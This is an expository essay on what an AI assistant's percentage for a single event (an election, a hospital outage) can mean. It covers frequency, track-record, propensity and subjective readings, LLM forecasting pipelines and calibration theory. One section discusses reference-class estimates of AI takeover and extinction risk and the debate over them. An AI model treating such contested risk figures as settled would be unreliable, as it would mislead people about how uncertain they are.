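# What an AI system's stated probability about a unique event should mean

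## What is an AI system saying when it gives a percentage for one event?

When users ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude who will win an election, or whether a company's takeover will go through, the answer often contains a percentage. This percentage is a *stated probability*, the number an AI system gives, in words or digits, for whether an event will happen. Many of the events people ask about are *single events*, which people treat as happening once or not at all. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for about a century over what the probability of a single event describes, without agreeing.

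A voter asks an AI assistant about an election, and the assistant gives a named candidate a 70% chance of winning. A hospital manager asks about the hospital's electronic records system, and the assistant gives a 3% chance of a major outage next year.

If the candidate loses, the voter may feel misled, but an answer of 70% leaves a 30% chance of losing, and events with a 30% chance are common. If she wins, 70% looks better, but so would 55% or 95%. The outage estimate is even harder to check. The manager should expect a year without an outage whether the chance is 0.3%, 3% or 10%, so such a year hardly helps to choose among those figures. An outage would be stronger evidence and would favor a rival forecaster's 10% over the 3%. It still wouldn't refute the 3%, because a single outcome can refute only an answer of exactly 0% or 100%.

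The statistician David Spiegelhalter made a related point about weather forecasts in his 2024 Scientific American essay *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. We can compare a temperature forecast with the temperature we measure the next day, but there is no true value to compare with a 70% chance of rain, because it either rains or it doesn't.

The difficulty remains even when the right probability is known in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained language models to forecast by rewarding good answers, and illustrated the problem with a fair die. If the question is whether the die will land on six, the best possible answer is 1/6. Yet a model that gives this answer never earns the full reward, and when a six comes up, it would have earned more by answering 100%.

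### What the rules of probability settle

In the standard mathematical theory of probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, probabilities run from 0 to 1 (0% to 100%), and a certain event has probability 1. They are also additive, which means that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. So if the candidate has a 70% chance, 30% remains for everyone else, and if one of her two rivals has 25%, the other has 5%. During the 2026 football World Cup, a ChatGPT card for the semi-final between France and Spain gave France a 59% chance of advancing and Spain 41%, according to the trade site DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results*. The figures add up to 100% because exactly one of the teams had to advance.

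The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above zero.

Suppose the assistant also gives a 10% chance that criminals attack the hospital's network next year, and a 2% chance that both an attack and a major outage happen that year. The probability of an outage given an attack is then 2/10, or 20%. The remaining 1 percentage point of the original 3% is the chance of an outage without an attack, so the probability of an outage given no attack is 1/90, or about 1.1%. A manager who learns that an attack has happened, and learns nothing else, should use 20% instead of 3%.

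A set of probabilities that obeys these rules is *coherent*. Coherence is worth having, but it is easy to achieve. An assistant that gives the candidate 70% and her opponents 30% is coherent, and so is one that gives her 20% and them 80%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that the axioms let one compute new probabilities from old ones, but set no starting values except 1 for what is certain and 0 for what is impossible. Length, area and mass, suitably scaled, also obey the axioms, though nobody considers them probabilities.

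### Four things the 70% could be about

To get from the arithmetic to a meaning, one has to add an interpretation. Four are serious candidates for an AI's number:

- On the *frequency reading*, the 70% is a claim about other elections: in races like this one, candidates in her position have won about 70% of the time.
- On the *track-record reading*, it is a claim about the forecaster: of all the events to which this assistant gives 70%, about 70% happen.
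- On the *subjective reading*, it is a claim about the speaker: the assistant believes to degree 0.7 that she will win, where the laws of probability constrain its degrees of belief.
- On the *logical reading*, it is a claim about evidence: the polls and other facts in hand support her victory to degree 0.7, whoever is judging.

Three of these correspond to the main concepts of probability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes: evidential support, a person's degree of confidence, and a physical feature of the world, with frequency as one account of the physical concept. Spiegelhalter finds the track-record reading in a definition that Alan Turing used in a wartime paper on codebreaking. It says that, given some evidence, an event is as probable as the share of "cases" in which one would expect it to occur. These "cases" could be repeats of the same situation or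 repeats of the same judgment. If they are repeats of the judgment, a 70% chance of rain is grouped with all the other occasions on which the forecaster gave 70%. Spiegelhalter writes that Turing's definition is probably his favourite, and that many people won't agree.

The choice of reading matters because the same answer can be right under one reading and wrong under another. Suppose candidates with a similar polling lead have won 85% of past races, while events this assistant gives a 70% chance have happened only 60% of the time. Its answer of 70% is too low as a claim about similar elections and too high as a claim about the assistant's record, but it might still accurately report a degree of belief.

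Accounts of forecasting use two terms from the frequency reading, even when they reject that reading. A *reference class* is the set of similar cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the case at hand. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurs in that class. Suppose a regulator's records cover 1,000 hospital-years (one hospital-year is one hospital observed for one year) and show 30 major outages, a base rate of 3%. Suppose also that 200 of those hospital-years come from hospitals running the same outdated software as the manager's hospital, and that 12 of the outages happened there. The base rate in that class is 6%. Both rates are correct, and the manager's hospital belongs to both classes.

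A forecaster can also treat a base rate as a first guess and adjust it. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether announced company mergers will go through. The system instructs the model to start from how often past mergers were completed, then weigh the good and bad signs for the particular deal. Because of this adjustment, the final figure is no longer an observed frequency.

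### Where the number comes from

What a percentage can mean depends partly on how the system produced it. In the simplest case, a language model, the program behind a chat assistant, writes it as text. Asked about an election, the model might write some reasoning about polls and incumbency, and then "70%". It generates all of this piece by piece, computing at each step how likely various continuations are and picking one. Those likelihoods are about the next piece of text, not about whether the candidate wins. The model produces the digits the same way as the words before them, without having to count past elections or check that the numbers add up.

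*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), places this case at the bottom of a scale, where the system calls the model once and the model can only output a forecast. The survey says any event forecast should give the probability that a question comes out "yes", given the information available before the moment of forecasting. The question must have a date and a criterion for its *resolution*, which is the forecasters' term for settling it. The hospital answer doesn't meet this definition until somebody specifies how many hours without records make an outage "major". *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests a remedy for people using ordinary chatbots. The user asks the chatbot to think like a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) and answer with a probability, but if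 the question is badly formed, to rewrite it and check the new wording with the user first.

Sometimes the assistant passes on somebody else's number, usually from a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Levy explains that a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. In November 2025, Google announced that users could ask its finance service about coming economic events and see the current probabilities from two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket (Dunnette, 2025, *Google Finance adds AI features for research, earnings and more*). The World Cup card in ChatGPT also took its odds from Kalshi and carried the label "Source: Kalshi" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*).

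Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, sent five chatbots the same message ten times each. They wrote as a user in Austin who planned to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race and wanted the current odds and a place to bet. In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market. Because the user asked where to bet, the result is poor evidence of how chatbots answer a voter who only asks who is likely to win. It does show that market prices are readily available to chatbots. When an assistant relays a market price as a 70% chance, the figure comes from traders, and a reader can tell only if the assistant names the source.

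The most elaborate estimates come from pipelines, which are programs that send a model out to search, run it several times and combine the results. The Astral Codex Ten post describes a trial of one built by the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. The blog's author wanted to know its chances and made the question precise by asking how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would fall by half by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After about five minutes it answered 7%, cited 212 sources and had used $8 of credit. Its explanation listed conditions that would all have to be met. Someone would have to produce a treatment or preventive that works against more than 200 viruses, regulators would have to approve it in time, and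 people would have to use it against a mild illness. Official statistics would also have to be good enough to show the fall, and the country does not routinely count colds. The estimate is therefore lower partly because colds could become rare without the statistics showing it.

A second company's system gave 8.8% on the same question, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one reads its ambiguous wording. Astral Codex Ten takes the agreement as encouraging. It is somewhat reassuring, but three forecasters who draw on the same public facts can make the same mistake, and the question won't resolve until 2040.

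*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable pipeline in full. Ten runs of a model research the question separately, each choosing its own searches and producing a probability. A supervising run then reads the reasoning of all ten, looks for disagreements (over the base rate, for example), searches again to settle them and proposes a new figure. The new figure replaces the average of the ten only if the supervising run rates its confidence in the change as high.

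The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% would be right, and they suspect that training on human ratings is the cause. Their system therefore moves every forecast away from 50% by taking the log-odds of the probability p, which is log(p / (1 − p)), and multiplying it by √3, about 1.73, a factor they took from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts. By that formula 62% becomes 70%, and 12% becomes 3%. The voter's 70% could thus come from a pipeline in which no run of the model wrote "70%", and the hospital's 3% from runs that averaged 12%. Anyone who calls such a figure the system's degree of belief has to say which part of the system holds that belief.

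The searching and the repetition have a large effect on the figure. On 64 market questions that closed in August 2025, Alur and colleagues' system did about as well as the market when it could search, but without search it did worse than a forecaster who answers 50% to every question. Different searches also lead to different answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows five runs of one system on one question. All five start at 50%, then drift apart as they find different evidence, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A user who saw only one of those runs could not tell from it that the others differed.

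Small design choices also affect the percentage. When a run in Murphy's system submits its forecast, the program raises anything below 2% to 2%. This matters a good deal for rare events like the hospital outage, because a run that arrived at 0.1% would submit 2%. For questions that come from a prediction market, the system also puts the market price into the model's instructions before the search begins, and afterwards it combines the results of five runs. The output is then partly the traders' estimate and partly the model's, and nobody can tell from it how much each contributed.

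### The chance of the event and confidence in an answer

Researchers and companies also publish figures for the "confidence" of AI systems, and many of these measure something else. One such measure is *answer confidence*, the probability an AI gives that its own answer to a question is correct. For example, an assistant might name Canberra as the capital of Australia and add "98% sure". In much of the research on language models' confidence, researchers ask trivia or exam questions with known answers, collect the model's percentages, and check whether about 90% of the answers it marked 90% are correct.

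A good result on such a test may not carry over to elections and outages. The name of Australia's capital was settled and widely published before the model was trained, but no training data records next year's outages. Spiegelhalter illustrates the difference with a coin. He asks people for the probability of heads before he flips it, and they readily say 50%. He then flips it, looks at the result, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and then repeat 50%, although the only uncertainty left is their own ignorance. A trivia question is always like the covered coin, while a question about next year is usually like the coin before the flip.

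With yes-or-no forecasts, it is easy to confuse the probability of the event with confidence in the answer. If the assistant answers "there will be no major outage", its confidence in that answer should be 97%, and "97% confident" tells the manager the same thing as "3% chance". But when the answer is itself a percentage, such as "3%", it can't be correct in the way that "Canberra" is correct, so confidence in it has to mean something different, such as how much the figure would be likely to change with more research. Some pipelines keep the two apart. Murphy has the model record a probability and a separate confidence level at each step, and the "high", "medium" or "low" from Alur and colleagues' supervisor describes whether it moved the forecast in the right direction. Low confidence in the hospital's 3% would mean that another hour of searching might change the figure to 1% or 8%, not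 that an outage was more likely.

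## Can the number be a frequency of similar events?

The frequency reading is attractive because a user could check it. If the assistant's 70% means that candidates in this position have won 70% of their races, the voter can look up those races and count the wins. But most of the writers who developed the frequency theory of probability held that it does not apply to a single race considered on its own.

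The English logician John Venn gave an early book-length account of probability as frequency in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He held that probability concerns how things behave, not how we think about them. Its subject is the series, a large collection of individual cases that vary unpredictably one at a time but show steady proportions together. Venn also saw that these proportions eventually drift. The drift is negligible in games of chance but not in social affairs, so he thought only games allow rigorous inferences. An election win rate for poll leaders since 1950, for example, averages over decades in which pollsters changed their methods and voters changed their loyalties, so it may not hold for next year's races.

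The mathematician Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture from 1940, gave the idea an exact form. He defined probability through what he called a *kollektiv*, an infinite sequence of observations that meets two conditions. As the sequence gets longer, the relative frequency of each result must approach a limit. If n(A) of the first n observations show result A, then

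P(A) = the limit of n(A) / n as n grows without end.

The limit must also stay the same in any subsequence that someone picks using only an observation's position and the results before it. This condition excludes regular patterns, which a gambler could exploit with a betting system that wouldn't work with dice. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the frequency of 1 is one half, but a gambler who bets on 1 at every second observation always wins.

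Deaths fit this scheme fairly well, as when von Mises takes a large group of healthy 40-year-old men and records whether each lives to 41. Elections fit it less well. Suppose the sequence consists of one party's candidates who led in the polls, in the order their results come in. Polls that overstate a party's support in one state tend to overstate it in others on the same night, so the losses come in clusters. Selecting only the races right after a loss would then give a lower win rate, which breaks the second condition.

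Von Mises insists that even in a perfect kollektiv, an event has a probability only as an element of the sequence, and that the same event can have different probabilities in different sequences. Where there is no sequence, he refuses to apply the mathematics, as with the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. He accepts that people may call that probable or improbable in conversation. But if the assistant's 70% is only conversational, nothing in his theory requires the other candidates to have probabilities that add up to 30%.

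Some statisticians still hold this view. Yap (2022), writing for statistics teachers, repeats von Mises's maxim that the collective comes before the probability, and applies it to unique events that fit no sensible collective.

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach also held a frequency theory, but he allowed people to speak of a single case's probability in a transferred sense. In his view, the number is the frequency in a class of similar cases, and we apply it to the single case because doing so works well over many decisions. This justification suits an insurer with thousands of similar policies better than a voter with one election.

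### Actual and hypothetical frequencies

A frequency theorist also has to say which events to count, and one answer is those that actually happen. The philosopher Alan Hájek has published fifteen arguments against this view, and the hardest to answer concerns small classes of events. If someone tosses a new coin once and then melts it down, the frequency of heads is either 0% or 100%, but few people would conclude that the result had been certain. If the coin is tossed ten times, the probability of heads can only be a multiple of 10%. Likewise, if only one election is ever held under some voting system, the frequency of a particular result can't be 70% unless we also count elections under other systems.

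The other answer is a hypothetical frequency, which is how often the candidate would win if the election were rerun endlessly. Von Mises defends infinite sequences by pointing to geometry, which uses infinite lines although every line we meet is finite. This is a fair defense for a die, because we can throw it another thousand times and watch the frequency settle, but nobody can rerun an election. Hájek has fifteen arguments against this version too, and the most damaging for elections is that there is no fact about how the endless reruns would turn out. If every rerun starts with the same voters in the same state of mind, the candidate may win all of them or none. If the reruns differ, her win rate depends on what we allow to vary. To decide how many reruns include a late scandal, for example, we already need the probability of a late scandal.

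The win rate also depends on the order of the reruns. An endless series that alternates wins and losses has a win rate of one half. Rearranging the same results so that two wins come before each loss changes the rate to two thirds, which is possible because neither wins nor losses ever run out. Imaginary elections have no order of their own, unlike throws of a die, which come in the order somebody throws them.

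### Which hospitals count?

These objections don't rule out a more modest version of the frequency reading. The assistant could mean only that outages occur at a certain rate in some large, real class of hospitals. The manager then has to ask which class. This is hard to answer because, as Venn explained, any one thing has indefinitely many attributes and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

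In the regulator's records, the rate of major outages was 3% for all hospitals and 6% for those with the same outdated software as the manager's hospital. Suppose also that the manager's hospital has run for ten years without a major outage, a rate of 0%. Next year at this hospital would belong to all three classes.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here seems to mean using 6%. With 12 outages in 200 hospital-years, the data fit underlying rates from about 3.5% to 10%, which is imprecise but usable. We can infer much less from the hospital's own record. If the risk were 6% every year, ten years without an outage would still happen 54% of the time, and even with a risk of 20%, it would happen 11% of the time.

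The advice fails when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 hospital-years come from hospitals that regularly test a backup system, and these had only 5 outages, or 2%. The manager's hospital also tests its backup. Suppose, too, that hospitals with both features supply only 15 hospital-years and one outage, or 6.7%. One fewer outage would have made that 0%, and one more would have made it 13%. Reichenbach's rule sets no minimum number of cases for reliable statistics, so the manager has to choose between a relevant class that is too small and two larger ones with different outage rates.

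The manager also can't use the rule to decide which features are worth narrowing the class by. Hospitals that have the old software and names beginning with S form a narrower class, and with enough records its rate would be reliable. Nobody would prefer that rate, because nobody thinks a hospital's initial affects its computers. In rejecting it, the manager relies on a judgment about causes that doesn't come from the records.

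A statistician would probably fit a model instead. The old software doubles the overall rate, and testing a backup cuts it by a third, so if the two effects multiply, the estimate is 3% × 2 × 2/3 = 4%. That estimate is sensible, but it isn't the frequency in any of these classes. It depends on the assumption that testing helps hospitals with old software as much as it helps the rest.

Someone who forecasts for many hospitals at once can check assumptions like this. Suppose one model gives each of 500 hospitals a 3% risk of an outage next year, and another gives each a 10% risk. The first implies about 15 outages and the second about 50, so the actual count will show that at least one model is badly off. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more generally that making many predictions together eases the reference class problem, and that purely statistical tools can then reduce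 it efficiently but can't solve it for an individual. The manager's hospital might be quite unlike the other 499, and the total would not reveal it.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that switching from the frequency reading to another reading of probability doesn't solve the problem. On the logical reading, someone has to choose whether the evidence is "a hospital" or "a hospital with old software", and the probability depends on that choice. On the subjective reading, a person who wants beliefs to fit the known frequencies has to choose which frequencies to use. A person who accepts any coherent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but Hájek objects that it is then unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions.

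Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. The chance of an outage is 3% given that the place is a hospital and 6% given that it is a hospital with this software. These figures don't conflict, just as the distance to Paris from Rome doesn't conflict with the distance from Madrid, and there is no further fact about *the* probability. This seems right, but as Hájek concedes, it leaves a practical problem, since the manager still has to decide which condition to plan around. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues similarly that calling the number a degree of belief doesn't solve anything until somebody says which objective considerations should constrain the belief.

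### Propensity: a chance that belongs to one event

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, wanted single events to have objective chances. In the 1950s he proposed that a probability is a *propensity*, the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result. One of his arguments used a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time. Someone mixes a few throws of a fair die into a very long series of throws with the loaded one. Six still comes up in about 1/4 of the series, but for the throws with the fair die the right probability is surely 1/6. Popper concluded that probability depends on the die and how it is thrown, regardless of which series the throw is in.

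The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that some valid conditional probabilities are not propensities, and the hospital's figures can illustrate this. The 20% chance of an outage given a cyberattack can be thought of as a propensity, an attack's tendency to bring the records system down. The overall chance of an outage is 3%, and 2 of those 3 percentage points come with an attack, so by the rules of probability the chance of an attack given an outage is 2/3. An investigator would find that figure useful, but it can't be a tendency, because an outage in June has no tendency to produce an attack in May.

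*The propensity theory* (2007) names this objection and the reference class problem as the theory's two difficulties. It proposes to solve both by restating the theory using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causality.

Even a repaired theory would have trouble with the voter's 70%. An election does have a set-up of a kind, made of voters, candidates, campaigns and rules. A coarse description of it, such as "a candidate five points ahead in October", fits many past races, so the reference class problem returns. Under a complete description, down to what each voter intends, the propensity may be close to 0% or 100%, but the assistant knows almost none of those details. Before the vote, the assistant's number could at most be an estimate of the propensity. After the polls close but before the count, 70% may still be a sensible answer, but it can't be a propensity, because the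 votes have been cast and no tendency is left to play out.

### When nothing similar has happened

Elections and outages at least have relatives. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried the method on an event that has none, human extinction by 2070 caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that exceeds people across the board. The aim was a *prior*, a starting probability for others to adjust. Depending on which classes one uses and how one combines them, the prior came out anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are the figures for a fifty-year period:

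| Reference class | Rate it suggests for extinction (weighted average) | Range within the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.10% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | near 0 to 58.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Arrival of a far more capable species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

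The species row shows how much the rate can depend on which species are counted. About half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out soon after humans arrived. If only humans count, the rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. The average across about 450 primate species is 0.11%.

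In the row for inventions, the observed frequency is zero, because no invention has yet wiped out humanity. Freitas-Groff gets a positive figure by assuming a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). After n inventions that haven't wiped out humanity, the probability that the next one will is 0.5 / (n + 1), or 1% when n is 49. The value of n comes from the records, but the answer is above zero only because of the prior. The overall estimate also depends on the method of averaging. Across all the classes, the weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75%, while a geometric mean, which is less affected by extreme high values, is about 0.03%.

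Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering with the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. Here, giving more weight to what humans did to other animals increases worry about AI. That is a good defense of using the exercise to locate a disagreement, but it doesn't make either average a frequency.

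Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should give estimates of AI existential risk no weight. They accept that unique events can have probabilities, and largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of estimating them. But they argue that nobody can justify these estimates to a skeptic, and that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. A forecaster might appeal to past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgment, but they think none of these is good enough here.

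They grant that the usefulness of past cases is a matter of degree. Experience is a very good guide to a coin toss. An estimate of someone's risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which insurers can tolerate. Past cases are a weaker guide to political events, and weaker still to extinction by AI. Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has seen. There is no comparable model for extinction by AI, because the unknowns are about technology and government.

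The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. By the end, the median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published graph.

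They also doubt that anyone could use past performance to tell which forecasters to believe. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another also knows it but never states a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. The totals are this large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either rule. Only the thousand or so with true probabilities below 1% affect the comparison, so a test made up entirely of such rare events could use about a thousand questions, which is demanding but possible.

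Their argument that forecasting skill may not transfer between subjects is stronger. If someone with a superb record of forecasting elections announces that aliens will land within a year, we don't start preparing, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. Similarly, a thousand correct forecasts about rare equipment failures might be no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

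A product manager at Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, argued in a published reply that policymakers can't avoid probabilities by avoiding numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, and people differ widely in how they interpret such words. Changes in a forecast can also be informative when its level is doubtful. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while newspapers were still publishing confident predictions in both directions. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a fair point in favor of numbers over headlines, but it is one example, chosen after the invasion, and there are many precedents for one country invading its neighbor.

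The reply also proposes giving more weight to the long-run forecasts of people who are repeatedly right about short-run questions, such as when AI will pass a given benchmark, because they probably understand the technology better. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, since forecasters can build up a record, but they deny that a good record there makes someone's forecasts of extinction more reliable. Nobody has shown whether it does. A follow-up to the tournament found that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, so a few years of benchmark results may not do much to resolve it.

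Another objection, from a reader's comment under the essay, is that if the risk is so uncertain, there is no basis for confidence in the essay's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A footnote partly answers this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That may be a reasonable rule for governments, but it only determines who has to produce the evidence, so it doesn't help a user who wants to know how likely something is.

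### Frequencies as evidence for the number

The voter and the manager have much better evidence than someone asking about extinction. An assistant that ignored the hundreds of past elections or the thousand hospital-years would usually make worse forecasts. Freitas-Groff cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, who report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it. In the merger system described earlier, the model is instructed to do the same.

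Suppose the assistant starts from 6% for hospitals with the old software, then reads that the supplier will stop issuing security updates in March, and raises its answer to 8%. The regulator's records contain no hospitals in that position. Some of the hospitals in the records may also have replaced their software after a warning, which would make the recorded rate lower than the risk for a hospital that keeps the old software. The assistant has to judge how much all this matters, because it can't work that out by counting cases.

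When the assistant says "Hospitals with this software had 12 major outages in 200 hospital-years," it is reporting a frequency that the manager can check against the records. If it goes on to say "Your hospital has a 6% chance of a major outage next year," it is also judging that this hospital is typical of that class and that next year will be like the years before it. The records are evidence for that judgment, but it could be wrong even if every count is right.

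## Can the AI's past accuracy give the number its meaning?

Next year at the manager's hospital will happen only once, but an AI assistant can give thousands of forecasts in a day. The track-record reading uses those forecasts as the reference class, so the candidate's 70% is a claim about every event to which the assistant gives 70%. These events need nothing else in common, so the class could include a Senate race, a merger and rain in Denver on Tuesday.

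The AI's past accuracy seems to give a single event's probability a meaning in terms of frequencies, because nobody has to find elections that resemble the one being forecast. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that this idea resembles the frequency definition of probability but doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions.

A forecaster whose stated probabilities match how often the events happen is *calibrated*. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a standard way to measure this. Suppose a forecaster has made t forecasts. For each percentage p, let n(p) be the number of times the forecaster gave it, and let r(p) be the share of those events that happened. The calibration score is

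C = the sum, over every p, of (n(p) / t) × (r(p) − p)².

A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero. If an assistant gave 70% to 60 events, of which 36 happened, and 20% to 40 events, of which 8 happened, its score is 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.7)² + 0.4 × 0 = 0.006.

Some forecasters have far worse records. Foster and Vohra quote Philip Tetlock's findings on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time. Anyone who knew this record had good reason to treat a pessimist's 70% as closer to 12%.

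### Two perfect records, two answers for one race

Calibration still doesn't determine the probability of a single event. Suppose we ask about one candidate in each of 100 races, and 50 of those candidates win. One forecaster says 50% every time. Another follows the polls and says 80% for 50 of the candidates, of whom 40 win, and 20% for the other 50, of whom 10 win. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but one gives a candidate in the first group a 50% chance and the other gives the same candidate 80%.

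The second forecaster's forecasts are more useful because they separate likely winners from likely losers. This property is called *discrimination*, and calibration doesn't measure it. A third forecaster, who also looks at fundraising, might divide the 50 strong candidates into 25 at 96%, of whom 24 win, and 25 at 64%, of whom 16 win. That forecaster is calibrated too, and may give the voter's candidate 64% rather than 80%.

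*The calibration question* (1984) treats calibration as a property of a forecaster's whole body of opinion, and concludes that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any one event. The first claim seems right, but the second is too strong. If all I know about a pundit's forecast is that such forecasts usually fail, I have a reason to doubt it.

### What Dawid proved

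Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each evening, learns the next day whether it rained, and has coherent probabilities throughout. Someone then checks the forecasts on selected days, using any selection rule that depends only on what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as "days with a forecast near 30%". Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days on those days shrinking to zero as the number of selected days grows without end.

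Dawid considered this bad news for the theory of coherence. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, and sensible ones know it, but a coherent forecaster has to rule out long-run miscalibration however bad the record so far. A forecaster who notices that it rained on only 20% of the "30%" days can't simply switch to 20% on such days. The 30% already took the past record into account, so the forecaster would be giving one event two probabilities on the same information. A user can make that correction without being inconsistent.

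The theorem also depends on feedback. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews results showing that a coherent forecaster who always learns the earlier outcomes expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the forecaster expects calibration only under further conditions. A chat assistant usually lacks this feedback, since it doesn't normally find out how its forecasts for other users turned out.

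Dawid later asked, in *On Individual Risk* (2014), whether stricter checks could pin down the probability of a single event. Suppose it rains every other day and a forecaster always says 50%. The forecaster passes a check on all days together, but fails a check that counts only odd-numbered days. The strictest version checks every set of days that one could pick using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all of these checks, their forecasts must converge over time.

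This result nearly gives each day its own correct probability, but it holds only in the limit. A forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of days and still pass, so, as Dawid concedes, the theorem gives no definitive value for any one case. The correct value also depends on what the forecaster knows. If a second forecaster also knows the wind speed, they may give various figures for the days the first puts at 40%, and those figures will average 40%. In the election example, the right figure is 50% for someone who knows nothing about the candidates and 80% for someone who knows only the polls.

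If asked for the risk that a prisoner will be violent after release, Dawid would give his personal probability and let others test many of his forecasts together. If the forecasts pass, people can have "some limited confidence" in the next one. He rejects judging forecasts by how close they come to objective individual risks, because he thinks there are no such risks.

### Good calibration without any knowledge

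A forecaster can also become calibrated without learning anything about the subject, but no fixed rule can guarantee calibration against a hostile opponent who controls the weather. If the opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that the calibration error is also at least that large. Oakes (1985) had proved this limit for coherent forecasters.

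Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that the forecaster wins if allowed to randomize, for example by tossing a coin to choose between 30% and 60%. The opponent may know the method but has to choose the weather before seeing the toss. Their later survey gives a short proof, which treats forecasting as a game:

1. The forecaster may choose only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and wants a low calibration score. Nature chooses the weather and wants a high one.
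2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its plan first, including any randomizing. The forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain from the plan and round it to the nearest allowed figure. Over enough days, the expected calibration score would be at most 1/k.
3. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference in such a game who has to reveal a plan first. So the forecaster has a randomized plan that does equally well without knowing Nature's.

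The plan uses past forecasts and outcomes but no meteorology. Foster and Vohra also describe a broader result by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test gives a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and would almost always pass someone who knew the true probabilities, a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can also pass it by randomizing their forecasts in the right way.

A good calibration score, by itself, is therefore weak evidence that an AI assistant's forecasts reflect any knowledge of elections. None of this suggests that assistants are gaming calibration tests.

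### Calibration within groups

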